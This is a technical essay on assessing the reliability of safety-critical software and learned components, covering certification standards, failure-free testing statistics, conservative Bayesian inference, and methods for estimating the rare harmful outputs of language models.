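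Reviewers can trace a requirement for the detector only to the network as a whole. They also cannot pick out weights that serve no requirement, because every weight contributes to many outputs. If the detector had learned to ignore any object with a certain sticker on it, tracing would not reveal this, although it should reveal a flight simulator hidden in conventional code.

A reviewer can usefully check the training program, the instructions to the people who labelled the images, and a sample of their labels. But the most important step in a conventional review, comparing the finished code with its detailed requirements, has no equivalent for a list of weights. DO-178C does cover data that changes a program's behaviour, which it calls parameter data items, and developers have to verify that such data are correct. This works for a table of engine limits, where an engineer can look up each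 entry, but not for weights, because a single weight has no correct value to check it against.

The code that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so one image exercises nearly all of it. Many networks also contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a single image will normally produce both negative and positive numbers. The developers could therefore report almost complete structural coverage, even by the Level A criterion, after testing one photograph of an empty yard. Incomplete coverage of a written program is a sign that something is missing, but tests of the network would almost never produce that sign.

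When the detector is a neural network, a test based on requirements can still show that the vehicle stops for a particular pallet, but it is weaker evidence about other pallets than it would be for written code. Jackson points out that software in general is not continuous, so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. With written code, though, a tester can often see that the same few lines handle both inputs. If a test fails, a programmer can correct some lines and use the traces to decide which tests to repeat. Retraining the detector to recognise pallets at dusk, however, may change weights throughout the network and cause it to miss things it used to detect, so the developers have to repeat all the tests.

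Independent checking may be worth more for a network than for a program. A second team that collects and labels its own test images could discover that the first team had photographed only clean, new pallets. If both teams took their images from the same public collection, the check would not really be independent.

**Configuration control** requires developers to be able to identify exactly which version of everything went into a product. For the detector, this includes the weights, the images and labels, and the training program and its settings. Despite its doubts about process, the National Research Council's committee thought that any case for dependability would have to rely on process to show that the software in the field is the software that people analysed. In the A320 recall, Airbus and the airlines had to know which aircraft carried which version before they could correct the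 problem.

Engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy. The detector's developers might use one tool to train the network and another to convert it for the vehicle's processor, perhaps by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Qualifying the converter provides evidence that the network in the vehicle behaves like the one in the laboratory. Qualifying the training tool is less informative, because it can reduce the loss function exactly as intended and still produce a detector that misses 1% of obstacles.

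### Replacing code requirements with data requirements

Supporters of learning assurance, the European aviation regulator's name for process requirements on learned models, reply that if the behaviour comes from data and training, developers should write requirements for those and check them as rigorously as they now check code. The vehicle's developers might require 5,000 images of pallets at dusk, with two people labelling each image separately. They could also trace every stated operating condition to its images and test results. New standards for learned components are moving towards requirements of this kind.

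The proposal would restore much of what the ordinary activities lose. A reviewer could usefully discover that the data has no images of wet pallets, much as a coverage report can expose a missing test. The proposal also addresses the part of development where avionics has had the most trouble, because engineers must describe the environment explicitly to decide what the data should contain. They can still get that description wrong. People labelling images will mark what looks like an obstacle to them, which may differ from what the vehicle can hit, a mistake similar to the one in the Warsaw requirements.

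The aviation record lends little support to this new work. The best result in that record concerns the step from requirements to code, which training replaces. Data requirements have no comparable history. The experts who wrote the older standards could draw on decades of experience with similar systems, whereas nobody yet knows whether using 5,000 dusk images instead of 500 would halve the misses at dusk or hardly change them. ONR seems to accept the difficulty. In its lessons about AI, it says that the reliability of these systems is hard to substantiate and that their performance needs to be established on some other basis, such as showing that they meet functional requirements. It also advises assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation.

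The conventional argument is strong because it can justify confidence that no faults remain, and hence that the failure rate is zero. Meeting data requirements can at best support the belief that the detector misses few obstacles, and the records of the data and training work do not show how many it misses.

Records of compliance with a development standard can make a measured error rate more credible. Suppose a vehicle's obstacle detector missed about 1% of obstacles in testing, and the records show that no test image was used in training, that independent people checked the labels, that the test images match the proportions of daylight and dusk where the vehicle operates, and that the vehicle runs the same weights the engineers tested. An assessor then has good reason to believe that the detector will miss about 1% of obstacles in service. Without those records, the true figure might be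 3% or worse. But even the best records give no reason to think that the detector on its own misses only one obstacle in 10,000.

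## Bounding the failure rate by testing alone

An assessor who cannot get a bound from development records can run the system many times and count its failures. Suppose the vehicle fails on each demand with the same probability p, and one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses n so that a vehicle with an unacceptable p would be very unlikely to get through. If α is the chance of passing such a vehicle that the assessor is willing to accept, then

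If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p therefore requires n tests without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. This means n must be at least ln(1/α) / [−ln(1 − p)], which is close to ln(1/α) / p when p is small.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. With a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the vehicle has to handle about 46,000 demands without failing. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 30,000 for 95% confidence. A target ten times stricter requires a test ten times longer, but going from 95% to 99% confidence lengthens the test by only about half.

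This derivation doesn't depend on how the system works. The number is 46,000 whether a programmer wrote the braking rules or a training algorithm set the weights, and it doesn't grow with the size of the network or the number of possible images. A valid test can therefore establish a moderate bound for a learned system just as it can for a written one.

The obstacle detector by itself would miss about 460 obstacles in a test of this length, so the test makes sense only for the complete vehicle, including whatever else catches the detector's misses. But the same statistics can still put a looser bound on the detector's own miss rate. If it misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, the assessor can say with 99% confidence that it misses no more than about 1.3% of obstacles.

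Here, "99% confidence" means that a vehicle exactly at the limit would pass the test only 1% of the time. This is not the same as being 99% sure that a vehicle that passes is within the limit, although an assessor who began by thinking every value of p equally likely would be about 99% sure after a pass. An assessor with good reasons to begin with a more favourable belief could accept a shorter test.

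### When the system fails during the test

A good vehicle can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 100,000 demands, ten times better than the target, still has a 37% chance of at least one failure in 46,000. The developers may therefore prefer a longer test that allows for a failure or two. To allow for one, the assessor makes the chance of seeing either no failures or one failure no more than α:

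(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

| Failures allowed | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 66,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,100 |

These are the lengths for the target of one in 10,000. A single failure adds about 20,000 demands at 99% confidence.

The assessor has to choose a row before the test begins. If the assessor instead plans to stop at 46,000 demands if there are no failures and continue to 66,400 if there is one, a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 1% to about 1.6%.

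At two obstacles an hour, one vehicle would need about 23,000 hours, or 2.6 years of continuous driving, to encounter 46,000 of them. A hundred vehicles could do it in about ten days. Testing on this scale is expensive but feasible, unlike testing to the targets used in aviation.

### Life testing and reliability growth

Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that just meets a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in 10¹⁰ hours. If the engineers test one copy, they should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, over a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait a million hours, or 114 years. Even that is optimistic, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

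Engineers normally correct a program when it fails, so its reliability should rise during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the successive improvements and uses it to predict the reliability of the latest version, without testing that version from the beginning. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. For one program, A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lay roughly on a straight line, which Butler and Finelli extended to the required 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

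If the line holds, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults. The last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 10¹⁴ test inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that a trend seen in six points continues while the failure probability falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

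Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, independently reached the same conclusion and explained why debugging slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in their data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A better model would not help much, because the failure record contains too little information.

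They also asked what an observer can conclude from a run without failures. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, they derive

probability of surviving a further t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the length of the failure-free run so far. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, this observer must first see a billion. An observer who can afford only 1,000 hours of testing and wants an even chance of a million must practically believe in the million already.

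In this work, Littlewood and Strigini showed how much testing each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. People often cite it as showing that no one can demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, a reading that Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging each result had become more important than the number of runs.

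### Conditions for a valid test

The formula assumes that testers draw demands from the operational profile, judge every outcome correctly, keep the system fixed, and present demands that do not influence one another. Ladkin and Littlewood set out these conditions for conventional software, in reply to engineers who hoped to derive a reliability level from their total operating hours. Each condition is harder to meet for a learned system, though not always for reasons specific to machine learning.

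Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. That combination never occurs in the supplier's operating records, so they show no failures, but a new customer's equipment might produce it occasionally.

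The test profile can differ slightly from the real one. If they differ on a fraction d of demands, the failure probability in use can exceed the tested one by at most d, so d has to be small compared with the bound. For example, if one obstacle in 1,000 at a site is of a kind missing from the tests, the vehicle might fail on all of those, and a tested bound of one in 10,000 becomes about 11 in 10,000. Few developers could show that their photographs match a real site to within one part in 10,000.

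The relevant difference may also be one that nobody thought to record. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Developers of a detector are less able to give such an assurance, because training may have made it depend on anything the training images had in common, such as the height of the camera.

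#### Reused test images

Machine learning teams usually test many versions of a model on the same images. Suppose a team trains 100 detectors that each miss exactly 1% of obstacles in the long run, and tests them all on the same 10,000 obstacles. Each detector will miss about 100, with some variation by chance. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the lowest count will be only about 75. The team would choose the detector with that count and report a miss rate of 0.75%, though that detector is no better than the others. In practice, the versions will tend to miss the same obstacles, which makes this effect smaller.

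Studying the misses and collecting similar training images is worse, because it fits the detector to the test. An assessor can avoid both problems by setting aside a set of obstacles that nobody uses until the design is final, then testing on it only once. For a bound of one in 10,000, every attempt needs a fresh set of 46,000 demands, which makes repeated attempts very expensive.

#### Unclear outcomes

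Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures. A contact sensor comes close to this for collisions, but people who label images do not. If they mislabel one image in 1,000, a test of 46,000 images will contain about 46 wrong verdicts, far more than the four or five real failures expected from a vehicle whose failure rate is at the limit.

An assessor who knows what fraction of failures the judge misses can compensate by testing for longer. If the judge overlooks a fifth of failures at random, the assessor can lengthen the failure-free test from 46,000 to 57,600 demands and make the same claim. This correction fails when the judge and the detector have the same weakness. A person labelling images may overlook the same grey pallet against a grey wall that the detector misses, and no amount of extra testing will then reveal the failure.

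#### Simulators

A driving simulator records the position of every obstacle, so it can classify outcomes almost perfectly, but a rendered pallet may not affect the network as a real one does. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce the glare or dirt that makes the vehicle fail. Simulated runs alone can never bring that assessor to 99% confidence in a bound for the real site. Littlewood and Strigini expected this kind of doubt to become the main one as computing got cheaper.

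#### Retraining and memory

Retraining produces a new system, and earlier successes are evidence of its reliability only if we have reason to think the change did no harm. Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction could reduce reliability by any amount, so confidence in the corrected version has to come from another long run without failures. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so its developers have to restart the test each time. At one staged obstacle a minute, the 46,000-demand test takes 32 days, so a team that retrains every month would never finish it.

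Demands also have to be independent. A camera can produce 46,000 images in an afternoon, but if they show only 50 pallets, the assessor has only 50 demands. Memory that persists between demands causes a related problem. Ladkin and Littlewood allow a program to remember earlier inputs while it handles one demand, for instance to calculate how fast a temperature is rising, as long as it then returns to a defined starting state. A vehicle that clears its map before each approach meets this condition, but an AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next does not, and its thousandth task may be riskier than its first.

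### Faster tests and better-chosen ones

Running tests faster than real time helps most when demands are rare. Butler and Finelli's figure of over a million years of testing is for a system that receives ten inputs a second, with each test taking a tenth of a second. If each test took the same time, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing, and one that receives one a month would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

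Simulation speeds up testing of the example vehicle because the vehicle meets only two obstacles an hour. If a simulator needs one second per obstacle, one computer could run 46,000 obstacles in about 13 hours, and 1,000 computers could run 46 million in the same time. If there were no failures, that would support a bound of one in ten million for the simulated world. The simulator's realism would then limit the claim.

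Importance sampling can also reduce the number of runs. The tester presents dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose fog accounts for one demand in 1,000, and the vehicle fails on one foggy demand in 20 but never in clear weather. Its true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so ordinary testing would produce about one failure in 20,000 runs. If the tester instead puts fog in half of 2,000 runs, the vehicle will fail about 50 times. Fog is 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500, and the estimate is 50 × 1/500 ÷ 2,000, again 5 × 10⁻⁵.

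The estimate is efficient because the tester guessed correctly where the failures were. The 1,000 runs in clear weather without a failure show, at 99% confidence, only that the vehicle fails on fewer than about one in 217 demands in clear weather. A single failure in those runs would have raised the estimate about twentyfold. So the method can measure known dangers with few runs, but it gives little protection against a danger nobody suspected, which is the main worry with a learned system. The tester would still need tens of thousands of runs in clear weather to support a bound of one in 10,000 without assuming that clear weather is safe.

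### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to calculated probabilities. A model can therefore answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

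To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which pushed it towards harmful answers. They weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to produce than the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method gave results that agreed with ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

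That agreement is good evidence for probabilities of about one in 10,000 and above. It is weaker evidence for rarer events, because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

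Their results also show that a precise estimate for one wording is almost useless as a bound on the failure rate in service, because that rate depends heavily on the operational profile. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised this to 1.5 × 10⁻³. If only one user in 1,000 chose that wording, it would contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability, which is 300,000 times the figure for the original question.

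*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end badly. It then makes extra copies of the few that seem most likely to do so and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous and together have 2% of the probability. The method might replace them with 50 copies weighted at 0.04% each, and if five of those end in harm, the estimate is 0.2%.

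Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the answers are sorted. But poor sorting makes individual estimates more variable. They can be zero most of the time and occasionally large, so an assessor who ran the method once and got zero would learn very little.

Estimates of zero were a practical problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of small models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Earlier methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned zero. Another method avoided zeros by recombining parts of the model's internal calculations as if they were independent, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

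Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that a probability of 10⁻⁸ might become eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that overestimated could do better. A safety assessor would usually prefer the second scoring, since an estimate that is too low may let a dangerous system into service. Parulekar and Liu also had to fit an approximate description of the model's internal calculations, and errors in that description carry over into the estimate.

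Forecasting predicts behaviour on more queries than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output in response to each of 100 to 1,000 queries. They took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them so that they should lie on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance.

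They then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the most dangerous query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the chance that at least one query would produce the harmful sentence, made from 1,000 queries, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the typical error for the most dangerous query was only a factor of about 1.5.

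Like the reliability growth models, this extends a straight line beyond the data. Jones and colleagues could check their line because they extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, compared with eleven for program A1. They suggest it would continue to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has tested that.

A forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot serve as a 99% bound. To turn it into one, a developer would need to know how large the underestimates get and add a margin to cover them, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. They also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, but people trying to get instructions for a weapon will change their wording when their first attempts fail.

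## Combining process evidence with failure-free tests

With tests alone, it takes about 46,000 demands without a failure to show, at 99% confidence, that a vehicle fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. An assessor who already has good reason to trust the development work should need fewer. To calculate how many, the assessor first writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability, and then applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence.

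Few people can honestly state a full prior distribution for a system's probability of failure. An engineer who has reviewed a braking program might be 95% sure that it has no faults, but have no idea how to divide the other 5% between failing once in 100 demands and failing once in 100,000. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the belief that the engineer can state. The assessor considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

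Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly to examine an argument that seemed to be used during the review of Sizewell B. The argument was that if experts are fairly confident the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a claim of one in 1,000 is so cautious that engineers can treat it as true. Without tests, supporting the one in 1,000 claim requires 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure. Any remaining doubt has to allow for software that always fails, so a doubt of 1% can by itself contribute one failure in 100 demands. Even a short test helps a great deal, because software that nearly always fails would soon fail one. For an expert with 99% confidence in a limit of one failure in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls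 from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 failure-free demands.

### How the calculation works

Suppose the assessor assigns probability θ to the system's failure probability being at most ε, a small number below the target p. The system then passes n independent tests. A system with failure probability x would pass all n tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ.

The belief places a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. The least favourable place is ε itself, since a system there was less likely to pass than any better one, and so gains the least support from having passed. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies somewhere above ε. The least favourable place for this is just above p, where the system misses the target by so little that it passes as often as any unacceptable system can. Bayes' theorem then gives

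minimum confidence that the failure probability is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Salako and Zhao (2022) state this worst case as a theorem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. An assessor with θ = 0.95 starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the system is good. Reaching 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by about 5.2. When ε is zero and p is one in 10,000, every 10,000 passes multiply the odds by about 2.7, so 16,500 passes are enough.

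| Initial confidence θ | Tests needed if ε = 0 | If ε = 10⁻⁵ | If ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45,900 | 51,100 | 91,900 |
| 0.9 | 24,000 | 26,600 | 48,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,500 | 18,300 | 33,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the numbers of failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in the running target of one failure in 10,000 demands. For a single vehicle that meets two obstacles an hour, a 95% belief that it is fault-free shortens the test from 2.6 years to just under one. A 50% belief barely shortens it. With a 10% belief, the formula requires about 67,900 demands, more than testing alone would, because the worst-case prior then puts 90% of the probability on a vehicle that only just misses the target.

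### Belief in fault-freeness

In the column where ε is zero, θ is the probability of fault-freeness, also called the probability of perfection. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) shows why confidence that a system has no faults is valuable for long periods of use. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it must be about one in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system has no faults is at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

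Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for the same effect. If an assessor is 95% confident that no faults remain and then sees n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely. The worst-case probability of this is about 96%, whereas an observer with no initial view would put it at one in eleven. Very little of that 96% comes from the tests, because the assessor was already at least 95% sure that the system would never fail.

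Tests are also a poor way to raise θ itself. Zhao considers an assessor who is 50% sure that a program is fault-free and 99% sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, confidence in fault-freeness never rises above about 50.5%, however many tests the program passes, because a program with a tiny failure probability would pass them too. When Zhao allowed only smooth, single-peaked priors from one standard family, confidence rose to 78% after 10,000 tests and 96% after 100,000, but a regulator could reasonably ask the assessor to justify that restriction.

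So most of θ has to come from evidence other than the tests, and for conventional software that evidence is the development process.

### Why known errors block the inference

The obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles in testing. The argument that process evidence cannot shorten the test for such a system has three premises:

1. A prior belief shortens the test only if it concerns failure probabilities below the target.
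2. Process evidence can support such a belief only by supporting fault-freeness.
3. A detector that is known to miss 1% of obstacles is not fault-free.

If all three are true, careful development of a learned component lacks the main benefit it has in avionics and nuclear power. This is the central obstacle to transferring the method.

Suppose the target is to miss no more than one in 10,000 obstacles, and good records and a large test make the assessor 99% sure that the detector misses no more than 1.3%. The assessor could hold that belief while putting all the probability on miss rates just above the target, so the minimum confidence that the detector meets the target is zero after any number of failure-free tests.

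This is the right answer for the detector on its own, since a detector that misses one obstacle in 100 doesn't meet a target of one in 10,000. The result matters more for the whole vehicle, which might meet the target if other safeguards catch nearly all the misses. The assessor's belief about the detector gives no information about whether those safeguards do.

Less cautious Bayesian inference gives less pessimistic results, but an assessor who starts out considering every failure probability equally likely still needs the full 46,000 demands, so the process evidence has not reduced the testing required. Bishop and colleagues accept that the worst case can be more pessimistic than any real expert's opinion, since most experts would allow some chance that the failure probability is well below ε. The expert could state an additional belief about those lower values, but people are very poor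 at judging such small probabilities.

The detector could also have a looser target of its own, such as missing no more than 2% of obstacles. A belief that it misses no more than 1.5% would then support the target, but the assessor would hardly need it, because a test on 10,000 obstacles with 100 misses already gives 99% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1.3%. Process evidence is most useful for targets too strict to test directly, and nobody can offer a credible ε for the detector at those targets.

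**Reaching a low failure rate without fault-freeness.** The weakest premise is that process evidence works only through fault-freeness. The formula does not require ε to be zero. Salako and Zhao say that driverless-car software "cannot be expected to be fault-free" and instead use a very small but non-zero ε.

Such a number is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be comfortable saying that a system is so simple, and so thoroughly checked, that its designers may have got it completely right. They think experts would be less comfortable saying that a system is too complex to be correct but probably has an extremely small failure probability. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, covers only systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A neural network with millions of weights is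 not simple in this sense, so its developer would have to argue that its failure probability is probably extremely small, perhaps from the record of earlier models.

A single observed failure proves that a system is not fault-free with respect to that kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that if the assessor's only stated belief was in fault-freeness, one failure also reduces the worst-case chance of surviving any future demands to zero, and no later run of successes raises it. This is because the rest of the prior could lie on systems that nearly always fail, and no stated belief excludes them.

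An assessor who has stated beliefs about small, non-zero failure probabilities can regain confidence after a failure, but needs more tests. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many demands would give about a 99% chance that the system handles the next 46 without failing. An assessor who begins with all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 including one failure. They then kept only how much of that prior lay below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those three amounts, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 including one. With the upper boundary at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, no number of successes would be enough after a single failure.

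They also warn against correcting the fault and restarting the count without including the failure. A more conservative approach is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the correction made no difference. If developers retrain a detector after each batch of misses, its record would soon contain hundreds of failures.

### Moving the belief somewhere else

Fault-freeness always refers to a particular kind of failure, so a developer can look for a kind the detector has never shown. Suppose all 100 misses in the test were small boxes more than 15 metres away, and the vehicle needs only 10 metres to stop. These misses don't rule out that the detector always finds a box within 10 metres.

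This is the most promising way round the argument, but it must meet two conditions. The developers must choose the narrower property before they see the test results, or test it afterwards on fresh obstacles, since anyone can find a property that happens to exclude a given set of misses. They also need a reason to believe the property holds that is independent of the tests counted in n, because an assessor who uses the absence of close-range misses to set θ cannot count the same tests again. A mathematical proof about the network might supply such a reason, but reviewing the network probably will not, because the belief requires a detailed understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components at present.

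Another option is to apply the belief in fault-freeness to the parts of the vehicle that people programmed. The code that compares an obstacle's distance with the stopping distance and then applies the brakes may be simple enough to be fault-free, as may a simple backup system. In the earlier division of the vehicle's target, the computer was allowed one failure in 100,000 demands. Showing that at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free demands by testing alone, and about 165,000 with a 95% belief in fault-freeness, though engineers can test such code quickly and automatically either way. Detection was allowed eight failures in 100,000 demands, and showing that still takes about 57,600 failure-free demands with real or convincingly simulated obstacles. The method doesn't reduce this part of the testing, which is the most expensive.

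#### The record of earlier models

Zhao describes how to derive a prior from earlier products of the same process. Each product has its own failure probability, and the process determines how these probabilities vary between products. If many earlier products have run for a long time without failing, the next one is more likely to be good. Zhao also distinguishes the proportion of fault-free programs among all those a process might produce from an assessor's confidence that one particular program is fault-free, two quantities that people often confuse. The θ in the formula is the assessor's confidence, but an estimate of the proportion would be a good basis for it.

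A rough calculation shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose a model is good if it fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and the assessor initially considers every proportion of good models equally likely. After k good models in a row, the probability that the next is good is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so reaching 95% takes 18 earlier models, all good. Showing that one model is good at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free demands, so 18 models need more than eight million. This evidence shortens the new model's test by about 28,000 demands. Relying on it is therefore worthwhile only if the earlier models have already accumulated their failure-free demands in service.

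The record also has to be favourable. If earlier detectors from the same process each missed about 1% of obstacles, their record is strong evidence that the next one will also miss about 1%.

One advantage of training over programming is that developers can repeat the training with different random starting weights and get 20 networks instead of one. Tests on all 20 would show how much the results of the process vary, which nobody can measure for a hand-written braking program. But the networks would share their training images. If those images contained no wet pallets, all 20 networks might miss wet pallets, and an assessor who counted their successes on a dry site as 20 independent results would be badly misled.

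### Is θ only an opinion?

A sceptic may object that 95% is somebody's opinion, and that a formula cannot turn an opinion into a measurement. The choice of θ does affect the result. If an assessor uses θ = 0.95 and stops after 16,500 tests, but the evidence justified only 0.5, the assessor should have about 84% confidence in the target, not 99%. If the evidence justified 0.8, that confidence should be about 95%.

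It is also hard to check whether an assessor's opinions are sound. People can score a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days with a 95% forecast of rain. To score a software assessor the same way, they would need to know which of the approved programs were fault-free, but faults that cause a failure once in several thousand years would stay hidden during the exercise.

Supporters of the method reply that assessments rely on such opinions anyway. Bishop and colleagues recall that at Sizewell B it was never clear how confident the assessors were in the accepted figure of one failure in 1,000, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Writing down θ at least gives people a definite number to dispute. A regulator who thinks 0.95 is too generous can see from the table that 0.9 would require another 7,500 tests.

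This is a good reason to state θ openly, but it doesn't justify any particular value. Salako and Muhammad list some of the evidence assessors use, such as long successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the skill of the development team. They also say that the best way to turn such varied evidence into partial beliefs still needs work. For conventional software, an assessor can at least point to a review in which several independent people looked for faults and found none. An assessor can't tell from records of the data and training how many obstacles a detector misses, so setting θ at 0.95 because of those records would be a guess. Setting it at 0.5 would barely reduce the testing required.

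### Doubts about independent tests

The formula also assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor isn't sure of this. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, the results are positively correlated and come in runs, as they might for a vehicle that drives into fog and fails on every obstacle there.

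The assessor states a probability, φ, that the test results are positively correlated. In the worst case, the system's failure probability is just above the target, and its results are so strongly correlated that it either passes or fails every test. Such a system almost always passes them all, so further tests cannot reveal that it misses the target. This case is a mathematical extreme, but Salako and Zhao describe realistic situations that look much the same to an assessor, such as when every test case is too easy or the checking program does not register failures.

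If the system may be fault-free, each further pass raises the assessor's confidence in the target, up to a limit of about θ/(θ + φ). With θ = 0.95, a 1% doubt about correlation (φ = 0.01) makes the limit 98.96%, so no number of passes can raise confidence to 99%. With a 0.5% doubt, 99% is achievable, but the test needs about 22,800 demands instead of 16,500.

For a system that certainly has some faults, even a very small doubt eventually outweighs the evidence from failure-free tests. With θ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁵ and a doubt of 0.5%, the minimum confidence reaches 99% after about 31,000 failure-free demands, peaks at 99.1% near 45,000, and then declines. It is about 90% after 300,000 demands and below 1% after a million. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed within a million, so continued success starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests.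 In one of Salako and Zhao's own examples, with 100,000 failure-free tests, a doubt of 0.35% raised the failure probability that the assessor could claim at 99% confidence from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.1, roughly 2,000 times higher.

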